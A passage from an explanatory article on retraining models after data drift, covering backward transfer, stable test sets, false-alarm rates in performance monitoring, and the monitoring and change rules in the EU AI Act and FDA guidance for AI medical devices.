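In the earlier invented matrix, the models of the first two periods score 92% and 93% on their own periods. The last model scores 90% and 92% on those periods, so backward transfer is (−2 − 1)/2 = −1.5 points.

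After a concept shift, a retrained model may score lower on old examples only because their labels are out of date. The same study therefore also tests its models on a stable set of facts that did not change. For the fruit scale, this set would be pictures of every fruit whose code is still the same. If accuracy drops on these pictures, retraining has done damage. The team should also check each class separately, since a gain on common fruit can hide a loss on a rare one.

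Once the new model is in use, monitoring must restart with a new upper bound and an empty running average. Each release also adds a chance of a false alarm. With a 5% limit per release, the chance of at least one false alarm across ten releases can reach 50%, so a team that retrains often needs a stricter limit for each model.

### Official rules on monitoring

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them. The Act does not specify how much accuracy a system may lose or how often it must be retrained. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes to a system that keeps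 learning are exempt if the provider specified them in the original assessment.

According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can also authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which lets a manufacturer retrain a model within agreed limits without a new application. Under its guidance for AI devices, issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, such a plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and validating them, and assess their effects. In draft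 guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after release. Neither document is binding.
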